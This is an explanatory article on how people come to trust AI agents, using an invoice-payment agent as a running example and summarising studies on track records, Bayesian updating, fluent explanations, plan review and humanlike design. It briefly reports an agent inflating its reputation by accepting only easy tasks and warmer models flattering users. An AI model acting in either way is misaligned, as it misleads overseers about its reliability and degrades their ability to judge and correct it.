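# How people come to trust AI agents: impressions, experience and verified track records

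## What are trust, delegation and a track record?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running code or sending payments, while a plain chatbot only answers questions. Anyone who uses an agent must decide how much it may do unchecked. For example, a firm might use an agent to handle supplier invoices. The agent reads each emailed invoice, identifies the supplier and the amount owed, and prepares the payment. Until now, a manager has approved every payment before it goes out. The manager must decide whether the agent may pay without that approval.

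The manager could judge the agent by how competent it sounds, since its notes on each invoice are clear and well reasoned, or by the cases that come to mind, such as the duplicate bill it caught in March and the payment it prepared for the wrong subsidiary. An impression is a judgment like these, based on an agent's manner or on remembered episodes, without a count of results. The manager could also open a log of the last 200 invoices and find that the agent got 194 right and six wrong. Studies of people who oversee agents can test whether they decide by impressions or by counts. Working out whether counts would serve them better is partly a matter of statistics.

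Firms can already buy much of this arrangement. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview* describes an agent that watches a mailbox for invoices, extracts the details and shows drafts to staff called "agent supervisors or overseers". Some of their review steps are compulsory in the preview release, but Microsoft intends to make them optional in time. In October 2026, Visa and two billing firms, BILL and Billtrust, announced a pilot in which agents start and complete invoice payments without human authentication, according to Business Standard's *Visa teams up with billing firms to enable AI-driven invoice payments* (2026). Bramwell (2026) reports in *BILL Payment Agent Completes Approved Invoice Payments in First Live Supplier-Portal Pilot* that these agents pay invoices the buyer has already approved. The manager in the example is thinking of giving up that approval.

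The manager, or overseer, is the person or organisation that decides what an agent may do and answers for the result. Delegation means letting the agent act, or letting its output stand, without doing or checking the work oneself. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) distinguishes delegation from consultation, in which a person asks an AI for suggestions but keeps the decision. By that distinction, a manager who reads and corrects every draft is still consulting the agent, even if it writes nearly all the text.

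How much to delegate depends on the task as well as the agent. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists task properties that affect this decision, including verifiability (how hard and costly it is to check the outcome) and reversibility (how far anyone can undo the effects). Invoice payments are easy to verify but hard to reverse. An accountant with the purchase order can quickly tell whether an amount was right, but money sent to a fraudster's account may not come back.

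People seem to feel this difference. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students carry out five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. The students gave it a lot of freedom to find a deadline in a folder or plan a schedule. When it drafted and sent an email to a professor, their trust averaged 3.10 on a five-point scale and their wish for the agent to ask before acting averaged 4.65. They did not react the same way when it checked which file to hand in for a grade, a task with higher stakes but one they could verify. The sample is small and narrow, but the results suggest that people's trust in an agent depends on the task.

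### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is believing that an agent will do the job well without being sure of it. Reliance is how people act on the agent's work, whether they accept, check or reject it. Trustworthiness is a property of the agent itself. For the invoice agent, it is how often the agent gets a payment right.

Much of this vocabulary goes back to Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review written with autopilots and factory controllers in mind. They define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Earlier writers had defined trust as an expectation, a willingness to take a risk, or the risky act itself. Lee and See distinguished these using a sequence from social psychology: beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes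 behaviour if circumstances allow. For an invoice agent, the gap between attitude and behaviour matters much more than the gap between belief and attitude.

How people use an agent can be a misleading sign of how much they trust it. A manager who trusts the agent completely may still sign every payment because the auditors insist, while one who distrusts it may approve 300 invoices without checking them because they are all waiting on the last day of the quarter. Usage data that show people approving more of an agent's actions over time therefore don't necessarily show that they trust it more.

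Risk is another reason why people's conduct can differ from their attitude. *Trust Us* compares Lee and See's definition with its best-known rival, in which Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) treat trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. The paper combines the two by proposing that a person weighs the attitude against the perceived risk to form the intention. So a manager can let an agent pay a $40 stationery bill but hold back a $400,000 one for signature, while having the same opinion of the agent in both cases.

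Trust is calibrated when it matches the agent's actual reliability on the task at hand. Lee and See plot trust against capability, which they label "trustworthiness". Calibrated trust lies on the diagonal, with overtrust above it and distrust below. In their examples of overtrust, pilots failed to take manual control even as the autopilot crashed their Airbus A320, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, so the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. In their example of distrust, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Losses from distrust are less visible, because nobody opens an inquiry when a firm pays every month to check invoices it could safely have left alone.

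A person's trust can be about right on average and still be a poor guide. Lee and See use "resolution" to mean how precisely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Trust has very little resolution if a manager feels much the same about an agent that is right 80% of the time and one that is right 99% of the time. Functional specificity means trusting particular functions of a system separately instead of trusting the whole, and temporal specificity means adjusting trust as capability changes. The manager should trust the agent to different degrees on domestic and foreign invoices, and should be ready to revise that trust as soon as the seller replaces the model behind the agent.

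A later review also called *Trust in automation* (Hoff and Bashir, 2015) examined 127 experiments, reported in 101 papers, in which people worked with an automated system. It sorted the variation in people's trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's stable, general tendency to trust automation. It varies with age, gender, culture and personality, according to the research summarised in *Trust in automated vehicles*. Situational trust depends on the moment, including the surroundings and how confident people feel in their own ability. Learned trust comes from knowledge of the system. As *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* explains, it has an initial part, formed before any use, and a dynamic part, formed during the interaction.

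All three layers affect how much the manager trusts the agent. Some managers like new software, and some feel they need less help because they are confident they can spot a bad invoice themselves. Only the learned layer concerns this particular agent. A log can inform both parts of that layer, because a new customer can read it before the agent handles their first invoice, and an existing customer can follow it as it grows.

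A log is one of several kinds of information people can use to judge an agent. Lee and See distinguish what automation does and has done (performance), how it works (process) and why its designers built it (purpose). Microsoft's agent attaches a tip to each field that needs review, explaining why it filled in that value, and the company writes that these tips "help you gain trust and confidence in the agent's work". They may, but they are information about process, and the agent can give a sensible explanation for a wrong account number. How often that happens is information about performance, and someone has to count the cases to get it.

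### What makes a log a track record

A track record is a log of all tasks of a stated kind that an agent attempted, with the outcome of each. For the manager to rely on it, the log has to include every attempt and cover only one type of task, and someone independent has to check each outcome against a definition fixed in advance. A log of activity is not enough. Microsoft's agent, for example, keeps a timeline of the key steps that the agent and people take on each task, but a user could read months of these timelines without learning what share of the invoices were handled correctly.

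Counting every attempt is harder when an agent can hand work back. Microsoft's agent asks a supervisor for help when it cannot identify a supplier with confidence, which is sensible. But suppose the manager's agent handed back 40 invoices in this way and the log of 200 left them out. The share it completed correctly and unaided would then be 194 of 240, or 81%, rather than the 97% the log suggests. Tomašev and colleagues describe a deliberate version of this problem, in which an agent inflates its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. A complete list of accepted tasks would not reveal this, so the log must also include the tasks the agent turned down.

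Combining results from different tasks can also make a track record misleading. Suppose 190 of the 200 invoices came from suppliers the firm had paid before, ten came from new suppliers, and all six mistakes were among those ten. The agent's overall accuracy is still 97%, but it got only four of the ten invoices from new suppliers right. *AgentReputation* (2026), a proposed framework for rating agents, keeps a separate history for each type of work because skill in debugging does not imply competence in security auditing. It also calls for an explicit statement of what each check examined, the method used, and what counted as success.

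For the invoice agent, success might mean that the right supplier received the right amount in the right account, once, by the due date. The firm has to write this definition down beforehand, because otherwise somebody may decide in hindsight that a payment four days late was close enough.

A verified outcome is a result established by a check that neither the agent nor its seller controls. Here an accountant could reconcile payments with purchase orders and suppliers' statements. Relying on complaints would not be enough, because a supplier who was paid too much may not report it. Even a proper check can miss errors at first. Tomašev and colleagues note that errors may surface long after someone has marked a task complete, and they propose correcting the agent's record retroactively when that happens.

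Most of what a buyer sees about an agent falls short of this standard. Testimonials are the clearest example because the seller picks them. Star ratings are part of a reputation system, which collects judgments of past dealings and shows them to people deciding whom to deal with. An average rating omits every customer who did not leave one, and those who did may have been rating the price or the friendly tone. Average ratings can also rise without a matching rise in raters' satisfaction, which is called reputation inflation.

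Feedback on an AI agent may not come from any actual dealing with it. ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for public registries where anyone can look up feedback on AI agents. It has been live on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), an empirical study of these registries, concludes that the feedback can be manipulated and is not based on verifiable interactions. *AgentValve* (2026) cites measurements by Xiong and colleagues in which a single top rating was enough to raise the median rated agent above a trust threshold of 90.

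Benchmark scores come closer to a track record because they count every attempt at a fixed set of test tasks, with success defined beforehand. But the tasks aren't the overseer's own work, and often no independent examiner is involved. Microsoft tested its agent's accuracy on 150 invoices of varying completeness and complexity, but its published FAQ gives only the number of invoices, not the score. Even a high score would cover only invoices that Microsoft assembled, and the manager's suppliers may send quite different ones.

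### How far a record should move a belief

Given a sound record, how much should the manager believe? Statisticians have a standard answer for repeated tasks that either succeed or fail, the Beta-Binomial rule, and Biswas and colleagues use it as the yardstick for rational learning about an AI. Call the agent's unknown chance of handling an invoice correctly *p*. The manager starts with a prior belief about *p*, and the rule expresses that belief as two numbers, *a* and *b*, which act like imagined past successes and failures. Then the manager adds the real ones. After *s* successes and *f* failures,

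Beta(*a*, *b*) becomes Beta(*a* + *s*, *b* + *f*),

and the expected chance of success on the next invoice is (*a* + *s*) / (*a* + *b* + *s* + *f*).

The addition follows from Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior belief by the probability of the evidence. A Beta(*a*, *b*) belief gives each possible *p* a weight proportional to *p*^(*a*−1) × (1−*p*)^(*b*−1). The probability of a particular sequence of *s* successes and *f* failures is *p*^*s* × (1−*p*)^*f*. Multiplying the two adds the exponents, so the updated belief is Beta(*a* + *s*, *b* + *f*).

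A manager with no view can start from the flat prior, Beta(1, 1), which treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After 194 correct invoices and six wrong ones, the prior becomes Beta(195, 7), whose mean is 195/202, or about 96.5%. That is slightly below the raw 97% because the flat prior includes one imagined failure. The result is the same whether the manager updates after every invoice or once at the end, and the order of the mistakes doesn't affect it.

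The rule also shows how much a single payment should change the manager's estimate. If the next invoice goes wrong, the mean falls from 96.5% to 96.1%. If it goes right, the mean rises by less than two hundredths of a percentage point. One bad payment should therefore lower the estimate far more than one good payment raises it, but still not by much. A firm prior makes the estimate change more slowly. Someone who starts as if they had already seen 900 successes and 100 failures ends up at 91.2% after reading the same log, which isn't irrational if the thousand imagined cases were based on real evidence.

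The rule assumes that each invoice has the same chance of success and that one result does not affect the next, so it needs a fixed type of task, which a track record supplies. Biswas and colleagues observe that a rational user would also be ready to start afresh when the same AI takes on a different task. The 96.5% figure is the middle of a range, and how much a record of a given length can prove is a separate question.

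Once the agent's accuracy has been measured, a firm can calculate what misplaced trust costs. Suppose the agent's true accuracy is 96.5%, a wrong payment costs the firm $100 on average, and checking an invoice costs $5 and catches every mistake. Leaving an invoice unchecked then costs about $3.50 in expected losses, so the firm should let the agent pay without a check. A manager who thinks the agent is right only 80% of the time expects to lose $20 per unchecked invoice and keeps checking, which wastes about $1.50 each time, or about $750 a month on 500 invoices. If a wrong payment costs $1,000 instead, the expected loss rises to about $35 per invoice, and checking is well worth $5. A manager who is so impressed by the agent that they believe it is right 99.9% of the time expects to lose only $1 and stops checking, which costs the firm about $30 more per invoice than checking would.

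## Does a fluent or humanlike answer earn more trust than its accuracy deserves?

A manager who has never counted an agent's mistakes can come to believe that it is right 99.9% of the time because every note it writes on an invoice is clear, refers to the purchase order and gives a reason for the amount. Research on how people judge written claims suggests that such notes would raise the manager's confidence even if some of the amounts were wrong.

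Part of the reason is that people treat processing fluency, the ease with which they take in information, as a sign of truth. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (1999), the psychologists Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against a white background. People judged the hard-to-read statements true about as often as expected by chance, and the easy-to-read ones true more often. In *Uniting the Tribes of Fluency to Form a Metacognitive Nation* (2009), Adam Alter and Daniel Oppenheimer reviewed many experiments of this kind and found that clear print, simple sounds and recent exposure to a related idea all made statements seem truer.

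People can correct for how easy or hard a text is to read when the cause is obvious. Oppenheimer found in 2006 that readers thought less of authors whose text was hard to read, but not when they could see that the printer had been low on toner. Readers of an agent's answer get no such clue, because the answer reads smoothly whether or not a detail such as an account number is right.

People also treat polished writing as a sign of expertise, and with human writers it was a reasonably good one. Someone who hasn't learned a tax rule tends to hesitate, misuse terms or leave gaps when explaining why an invoice breaks it, so a well-organised explanation usually came from someone who had learned the rule. Bluffing takes skill and effort, so most people can't keep it up for long.

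A language model can produce a convincing wrong answer as easily as a right one. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) point out that models are trained to predict the next word, which favours coherent and plausible text over factual accuracy. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) list the marks of expertise that models reproduce, including citations, structured answers and assertive phrasing. They argue that users mistake this stylistic polish for reliability.

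### What people think a model knows

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) measures this mistake most directly. It compares people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence, which is the probability it assigns internally to its answer and which users normally don't see. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on subjects from high-school to professional level, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. Each model then wrote an explanation of its answer. In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 questions with these explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

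The researchers scored both sets of estimates in two ways. Expected calibration error measures how far confidence is from accuracy. It sorts the answers into groups by stated confidence and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (|*B*| / *N*) × |average confidence in *B* − share correct in *B*|,

where *B* is a group, |*B*| is the number of answers in it and *N* is the total. If people say 90% for a group of answers and only 60% of them are right, that group's gap is 0.30. Discrimination measures whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This is close to what Lee and See call resolution.

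| Model and measure | Model's own confidence | People, ordinary explanations | People, wording matched to the model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, calibration error | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| GPT-3.5, discrimination | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2, calibration error | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| PaLM 2, discrimination | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini, calibration error | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
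| GPT-4o mini, discrimination | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

People's calibration errors were much larger than the models' on the multiple-choice questions, mainly because people overestimated how often the answers were right, though the gap was small for GPT-4o mini. Some of the overconfidence may come from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately spread them across levels of model confidence, which brought in many that were hard for the models. GPT-4o mini got 63% of the chosen trivia questions right, but 85% of the 5,000 they were drawn from. Participants who expected its usual accuracy would understandably have been too confident.

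That doesn't explain why people were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. On the same questions, the models' internal probabilities distinguished right from wrong answers about 75% of the time, while people reading the explanations did so about 60% of the time. The probabilities contained information about which answers were unreliable that the explanations did not convey.

In a second experiment, with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues varied how long the explanations were and how sure they sounded. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while a third kind of response gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident in answers with no explanation. But long explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination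 was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, which is moderate evidence that there was no real difference.

Processing fluency can't easily explain this effect, since 115 words take more effort to read than nine. It seems more likely that people treat detail as a sign of expertise. An overseer should therefore be careful with an agent that attaches a full paragraph to each payment. The paragraph is useful if someone checks it against the purchase order, but if nobody does, it may only make the payment feel safer.

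Wording also had a strong effect, which could be used to improve people's judgments. People were least confident when an explanation began "I am not sure", more confident when it began "I am somewhat sure", and most confident when it began "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues simulated matching the wording to the model's internal confidence by keeping only the judgments where the two happened to match, so that a low-confidence answer came with "I am not sure". With GPT-3.5, people's calibration error fell from 0.264 to 0.150 and their discrimination rose from 0.589 to 0.694.

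These figures somewhat overstate how well the repair works, because the researchers chose the cut-offs between low, medium and high confidence that gave the best scores on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, GPT-3.5's figures were 0.203 and 0.649, still better than with ordinary explanations. Another experiment with 81 people and differently worded prompts gave similar results.

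But better-informed confidence did not lead to better decisions. On the multiple-choice questions, people also had to give their own answer, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Matching the wording to the model's confidence didn't improve people's answers, because they could see that the model was unsure but had no better answer themselves. The invoice manager, by contrast, can act on a note that reads "I am not sure this is the right account" by ringing the supplier concerned.

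Models could word their answers this way by default, but training may discourage it. Developers often tune models on people's choices between answers. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that this favours the long, detailed explanations people prefer, and that the same preference affects public leaderboards based on users' votes. They also suggest that once a model has chosen an answer, it produces whatever text best fits that answer, so the explanation sounds assertive even if the choice was close.

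### Does knowing the subject help?

Steyvers and colleagues found little sign that people who think they know a subject are better at judging whether an AI's answers are right. They asked participants how well they would do on each topic unaided. For GPT-3.5, those who expected to get more than half the questions right had a discrimination score of 0.600, against 0.579 for the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. The two groups' calibration error was almost the same. But few participants were experts. The median participant expected to score between 30% and 45%, depending on the topic, and people's ratings of their own knowledge are only a rough guide to what they know. The result is therefore evidence that self-assurance gives little protection against well-written wrong answers, but weaker evidence about real knowledge.

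*Not All Trust is the Same* (2026) reports an experiment in which the effect of explanations on people's stated trust depended on both their knowledge of the subject and how the researchers had arranged the decision process. An explanation that helps a knowledgeable person in one arrangement may therefore not help in another. Stated trust and actual reliance also showed different patterns.

An evaluator's attention may matter as much as their knowledge. Oliveira and colleagues had people evaluate answers from several models over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues and accepted well-formed but wrong answers as credible. They also tended to conflate criteria that the forms scored separately, such as correctness, relevance and consistency. The researchers changed the forms between rounds too, so they can't attribute the shift to density alone.

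### Does a confident answer from a newer model mean more?

The Steyvers experiments used older models, GPT-3.5 (2022), PaLM 2 (2023) and GPT-4o mini (2024). Current models answer far more of such questions correctly. If they also said so whenever they didn't know an answer, readers could safely take a confident tone as a sign of knowledge.

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025), tests models on factual questions and lets them decline to answer. Ordinary accuracy scores encourage guessing because a wrong answer scores the same as a blank, so AA-Omniscience deducts points for wrong answers. Its "hallucination rate", more plainly a guessing rate, counts only the questions a model didn't answer correctly, and is the share of those on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

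The rate has fallen sharply in some cases. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort. But the leading models differ widely. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, from October, gives 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In November the firm measured 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort.

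Suppose two models each know the answer to 60 of 100 difficult questions. If one guesses on 59% of the other 40, it gives about 24 wrong answers, so 28% of its answers are false. If the other guesses on only 4%, it gives one or two wrong answers, and under 3% of its answers are false. The benchmark doesn't measure tone, and a model may word some of its guesses cautiously. But when answers from the two models sound equally confident, a reader can't tell from the wording which model wrote which.

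A model can also have a low guessing rate without knowing much. In one set of Artificial Analysis results, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest guessing rate, at 1%, while Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%. A model that declines nearly everything rarely misleads anyone, but it would complete few tasks. The overseer needs to know both how often an agent is right and how often it goes ahead when it should have asked.

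### Plans that look right

Agents usually explain what they are about to do, and an overseer who approves a plan is trusting more than a single answer. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people judge such plans. In the study, 248 people carried out six everyday tasks with an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo, another old model, in a simulation with no real money. The agent wrote a numbered plan and then turned each main step into one action. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plans, correct the actions as they happened, do both or do neither. The researchers asked everyone at each stage whether they trusted it to give a correct outcome.

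The researchers had picked three tasks for which the agent's plan was flawed and three for which it was sound. In the currency task, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars. The plan put both transactions into one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it left one out. Nobody who had to accept this plan as written got both transactions done.

The study's task-by-task results make it possible to compare trust with success in the group of 63 who could change nothing:

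| Task | Plan | People who trusted the plan | Runs with a correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Set alarms | Sound | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | Sound | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% |

Trust stayed between 79% and 94%, while the success rate ranged from 0% to 98%. Among all participants who could not edit the plans, trust averaged about 87% for both flawed and sound plans. Across the study, the correlation between a plan's quality and trust in it was only 0.056.

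Seeing the agent carry out the currency task helped some people, but about half of those who had to accept the plan still trusted the outcome after the agent had skipped a transaction. The plan for the trip to Japan was sound, but when carrying it out, the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Reading the plan would not have revealed that mistake, and more than half of the 63 people trusted a wrong result.

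He and colleagues think the plans misled people by looking plausible. The plans all had a clear, logical structure and covered most of what the user had asked for. "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement," one participant wrote. This explanation is likely, but the experiment didn't test it, since nobody saw a badly written plan for comparison. To spot the flaw in the currency plan, participants also had to remember from the tutorial that each step allowed only one action. The results do show that people's trust hardly depended on whether the plan would work.

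Letting people edit the plans did not solve the problem. Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. Some repaired the currency plan, raising its success rate from zero to between 10% and 13%. But people also damaged plans that had been fine. When nobody could correct the agent's actions, the alarm task succeeded 95% of the time with the original plan and 75% of the time after people could edit it. Editing made people less confident in the plans but did not match their trust any better to the plans' quality, so an overseer who feels more doubtful after reviewing an agent's plan has not necessarily learned anything about it.

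### Humanlike manner

An agent can also impress people by seeming human. Zhou, Zhao and Zhao, in *The Impact of Anthropomorphism in Artificial Intelligence Agents on Human-Agent Trust*, combined 62 studies with 18,878 participants and found a moderate positive correlation between trust and humanlike features such as voice and personality. Some of that correlation could arise because people who already trust a system come to see it as more humanlike. Experiments can rule this out by varying the features directly. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026) describes an experiment by Waytz and colleagues in which people trusted a self-driving vehicle more when it had humanlike features.

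*Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of trust, and humanlike design can affect both. Cognitive trust is a judgment of ability and reliability, while affective trust comes from warmth and emotional connection. A friendly voice can make a system seem both more competent and better-intentioned. Warmth may be part of doing the job well for a companion app, but it does not affect whether a payment goes to the right account.

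Warmer models may even be less accurate. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which training language models to be warmer and more empathetic made them less reliable and more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. If this holds generally, a manager who picks the friendlier of two agents could be picking the one that makes more mistakes.

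But humanlike presentation doesn't always raise trust. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie and Druga (2024) gave 954 people descriptions of fictitious AI products, worded in either humanlike or plain technical terms. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the products with humanlike descriptions, and the type of product seemed to matter more. This is good evidence about marketing copy but weaker evidence about agents that hold conversations, because reading that a product "understands" its users is a much weaker experience than talking to something that appears to.

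In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 470 people watched either no video or a short one presenting language models as machines, tools or companions. Those who saw the companion video credited the models with more mental capacities, such as having intentions. In a follow-up with 604 people, the machine video made participants less likely to rely on logically inconsistent answers.

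This effect is useful but narrow. A reader can spot an inconsistent answer without knowing the subject, because the contradiction is on the page. Chen and colleagues note earlier work in which people responded strongly to whether a model's answers were consistent, and less to whether they were correct. Reminding a manager that the agent is a machine might help them catch a note that gives two different totals, but it would help less with a consistent note whose only total is wrong.

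AI agents often combine a humanlike manner with explanations of what they are doing, and each may raise trust separately. In *Please Take Over*, real estate agents were more willing to hand apartment valuations to an AI system when the system was explainable. Deng, Li and Zhang (2024), in *Delegation of Purchasing Tasks*, registered an experiment to separate the two effects when people delegate shopping to an AI agent. They planned to assign about 300 people to each of four groups: an agent with explanations, one with a humanlike persona, one with both and one with neither. Participants would also play a trust game with the agent, so that the researchers could compare people's stated trust with their behavior. This design can show whether a persona adds anything once people have an explanation, or whether each makes the other more persuasive. Researchers would also have to vary the agent's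 accuracy to learn whether the added trust is deserved.

Trust of this kind probably affects how much people delegate to AI agents. Wheeler and colleagues asked 289 American adults about 45 possible uses of agents, from booking travel to managing money. People who trusted the agent more for a task also wanted more of that task automated, though many still wanted to make the final decision. These are stated preferences, and the survey can't show that trust caused them. People who had already used AI for a task also wanted more of it automated, so their willingness to delegate may depend partly on what they learned from using it.

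## What do people conclude from, and remember of, their own experience with an AI?

After a few months with the invoice agent, the manager can judge it by more than the tone of its notes. The agent has paid some suppliers correctly and some wrongly, and the manager has seen at least some of these payments. How much the manager learns from them depends first on finding out which ones were wrong.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how much this matters. Students answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on science, logic and probability, and then discussed five of them with a chatbot running on GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model. The researchers told the chatbot to argue for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations, depending on the group, and against the student's own answer in the fifth.

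In the first experiment, 123 students learned the right answer after every conversation, and they relied less on assistants that had been wrong more often. In the fifth conversation, 95% of those whose assistant had always been right adopted its answer, compared with 80% of those whose assistant had been right half the time and 61% of those whose assistant had always been wrong. Still, 61% is high for an assistant that had been wrong all four times. The students were unsure about the fifth question, and the researchers estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance.

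Another 128 students went through the same procedure without learning the correct answers, and for them the assistant's history made no difference. The paper's overall figures for people without feedback are 48% for the consistently wrong assistant and 38% for the consistently right one. Students could tell little from the conversations themselves about whether the assistant was right. In the first experiment's final round, they adopted false answers at least as often as true ones (82% and 76%, a gap that could be chance).

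Jones and colleagues also found that people tended to rely heavily on the assistant from the start, and to rely on it less only when they saw errors. If the same holds for agents, a manager who never reconciles the payments will keep trusting the agent about as much as on the first day, and may mistake not having seen any errors for a good record.

### Learning at half speed

Biswas and colleagues studied how people learn when they see the right answer every time. In their study, 240 American adults worked with an AI assistant on three jobs: spotting grammatical errors, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. The researchers scripted the assistant's answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. Each person did ten rounds of each job, in random order, for 7,200 rounds in all. In each round, they either let the AI answer or answered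 themselves. They then saw the AI's answer and the correct one, and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

The researchers compared these estimates with the Beta-Binomial rule. To apply it, they had to know how firmly each person held their starting belief. They therefore asked people in advance what they would think if the AI's next answer were right, and what they would think if it were wrong. Someone who expects to change their mind a lot has a loose belief, equivalent to only a few imagined past cases. After result number *t*, the rule changes the estimate by

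(result − previous estimate) / (*n*₀ + *t*),

where the result is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, the previous estimate is the rule's own, and *n*₀ is the number of imagined cases. People moved in the direction of the rule, but only 0.52 times as far.

Suppose the manager initially believes that the agent gets 80% of invoices right, and holds this belief as firmly as if they had already seen eight correct invoices and two wrong ones. The agent then gets the first real invoice wrong. The rule lowers the estimate by 0.80/11, or 7.3 points, to 72.7%, while a manager who moves half as far ends up at 76.4%. If the agent gets only three of the first ten invoices right, the rule gives (8 + 3)/20, or 55%, but a manager who makes only half of each adjustment is still at 67.5%.

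People may update slightly faster than the measured speed of 0.52. The rule's steps depend on people's guesses about how they would react, and random error in those guesses would lower the measured speed. Many of the guesses were unusable, so the main estimate covers 3,430 updates. When the researchers substituted values for the unusable guesses, they could include 6,560 updates and got nearly the same result, between 0.47 and 0.49.

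Beliefs also carried over from one job to the next. People whose belief in the AI was 10 points higher at the end of one job started the next one 3 to 4 points higher. This could mean that some people think well of AI in general. When the researchers compared each person only with themselves, the difference shrank to 0.4 points, which could be chance. But each person changed jobs only twice, so that comparison can't rule out a real effect. The random order of the jobs gives better evidence. People who had just seen a more accurate AI started the next job with higher expectations, and the paper's estimate implies that they started about five points higher after the 90% job than after the 30% job.

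Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over from one task to another as irrational, which seems too strict, since an AI's success at one task can be evidence about a similar one. The danger is that people generalize too far. A manager who has watched the agent draft excellent emails to suppliers may start it on foreign tax forms with more freedom than the evidence justifies.

The participants mostly acted on what they believed. A belief 10 points higher raised the odds of letting the AI answer by about a fifth. With beliefs held constant, 10 points more confidence in their own ability lowered those odds by about 14%, although there was no clear effect in the first round of a job. This supports the paper's abstract, which says that self-confidence reduced reliance on the AI, but contradicts its introduction, which says that self-confidence had no effect once beliefs were held constant.

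People's starting estimates varied widely. They were about 8 points higher for each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation, and were also higher among people who knew more about AI. Since people change their estimates slowly, these differences can last through many invoices.

### Why an easy mistake counts for so much

Suppose the agent correctly handles a complicated invoice in three currencies, then adds $40 and $60 and gets $90. Many managers would conclude that it can't be trusted with numbers at all, because people expect an AI to find difficult what humans find difficult. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) call this assumption "human projection" in *Human Learning about AI*.

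The manager would be right to worry if this were a human clerk. Suppose half of all clerks are strong at arithmetic and half are weak. On an easy sum, strong clerks fail 1% of the time and weak ones 20%, so a failure raises the chance that a clerk is weak from 50% to 95%. On a hard problem, strong clerks fail 40% of the time and weak ones 80%, so a failure raises that chance only to 67%. Solving a hard problem is also stronger evidence that a clerk is strong than solving an easy one. Standardised tests commonly use models with this property to estimate students' ability.

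Failing an easy question is stronger evidence of low ability than failing a hard one only if people and the AI find the same questions easy. In August 2023 Dreyfuss and Raux gave ChatGPT 3.5 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. It got 82% right, while the adults they recruited averaged 67%. But it failed roughly a fifth of the problems people found easy and roughly a fifth of those they found hard, so a failure on an easy problem was no stronger evidence of its overall ability than a failure on a hard one. That model is long out of date, but the study is still useful for how people judged it.

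The researchers asked 911 people to predict ChatGPT's answers. On average, they expected it to get about 90% of the easiest problems right and 65% of the hardest, but its actual success rate was nearly the same at every difficulty. Participants then saw how it had done on one problem and revised their estimate for a different, hard problem. As expected, a failure lowered their estimates more when the problem they saw was easy, and a success raised them more when it was hard. Difficulty made about twice as much difference after a success as after a failure. A manager could therefore go just as wrong by seeing the agent solve something very hard and assuming it can do the rest.

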